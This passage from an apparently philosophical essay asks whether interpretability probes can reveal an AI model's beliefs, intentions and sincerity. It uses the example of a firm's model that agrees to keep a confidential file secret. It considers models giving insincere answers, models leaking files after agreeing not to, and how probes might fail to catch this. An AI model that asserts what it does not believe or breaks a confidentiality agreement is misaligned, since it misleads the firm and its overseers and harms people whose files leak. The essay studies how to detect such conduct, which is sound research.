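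This is a strong objection to using existing probes to detect beliefs, but it doesn't show that probes can't detect them. Researchers could hold the evidence about a file fixed, make the consequences of disclosing it worse, and see whether the probe's score changes. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for this would be a research task in itself, which leaves open that someone could do it. The objection also matters less for agreements than for claims, since a model that merely accepts that the files are confidential can still sincerely agree to the terms.

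Friedman and Duede see a similar problem with intentions. They discuss Williams (not Bernard Williams), who looked for intentions in the representations that guide a model's writing, such as those that steer a couplet towards its rhyme. These can represent something at least ten tokens ahead, though an intention to keep a file secret for an hour would have to span far more. Williams doubts that they involve commitment, because a model heading for "hat" may also be influenced by "cat". Friedman and Duede reply that people who have settled on a plan often keep a fallback in mind, and sometimes choose their plan so as to leave one open. The same activations could suggest either a weak commitment or a sensible backup, and to find out which, we would have to see what the model does when its plans fail.

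In an analogy from neuroscience, biologists applied electrical fields to whole electric fish to study how the fish keep their signals from interfering. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that prey produce much more localised signals. When they tested with localised signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. The biologists learned what to look for by watching the fish's behaviour, but they still had to look inside the fish to find the mechanism.

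Philosophers will also disagree about what the attitude is. For a dispositionalist, activations are evidence about what the model would do in situations nobody has tried. If a probe and the model's behaviour still conflicted however many situations one tested, a dispositionalist would side with the behaviour. A representationalist thinks that a suitable internal state could be the attitude itself, so it could be present even when something stops the model from acting on it. A representationalist therefore needs good evidence that the model uses the state, since it might otherwise be only a trace left by other processing.

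### Probing the firm's model

Suppose the firm has a truth probe that works on its other files and applies it when someone asks about the Harlow file, which is confidential.

| What the model writes | What the probe suggests it represents as true | What a dispositionalist could infer | What a representationalist could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's confidential" | It is confidential | The model will probably treat it as confidential in untested situations too | A belief probably lies behind the answer |
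| "It's confidential" | It is public | The answer may be an isolated habit, so lapses are likely | The model may be saying what it doesn't believe |
| "It's public", after a clerk insists | It is confidential | The model may recover once the pressure ends | The belief may have survived the false statement |

Each inference depends on the probe's accuracy. In the last two rows, the firm should first check whether the conversation has changed what the probe measures. Testing the probe on labelled files unrelated to the conversation would catch a general breakdown, but not a selective reversal like the one Lampinen and colleagues found.

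A mismatch between the probe's result and the model's answer may be weak evidence of insincerity, even if the probe is usually right. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 "yes" answers are insincere, and the probe flags 90% of the insincere answers but also 10% of the sincere ones. It would flag 45 insincere answers and 95 sincere ones, so only about a third of the flagged answers would be insincere.

A probe's finding that the model represents "the file is confidential" as true is also little evidence of whether the model intends to keep the file secret. A thief can believe that a document is confidential, and may want it for that reason. To test the agreement itself, the firm could save many conversations just after the model says yes, continue each one repeatedly, and record how often the model leaks a file. It could then train a probe to predict the leak rate from the activations at the yes, and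 test it on new conversations. As Gilg and colleagues did, it should compare the result with a probe trained on another program's encoding of the same text, because leaks might just be more common when the clerk's first message was chatty, which anyone could learn by reading it.

If the first probe does better, the firm could steer the model along that probe's direction. It could alter the stored results for "Yes, I agree" without changing the words, as Beckmann and Butlin did with an assistant's earlier turns, then have a clerk ask for a file an hour later. If the model leaked more files while its grasp of the terms and its other work stayed the same, something beyond the written words would have been helping it keep the agreement. A representationalist could reasonably call that an intention, and a dispositionalist would have learned part of what produces the pattern of refusals. If nothing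 changed, the firm might have altered the wrong activations, or the model might work out what to do from the words in its context each time someone asks.
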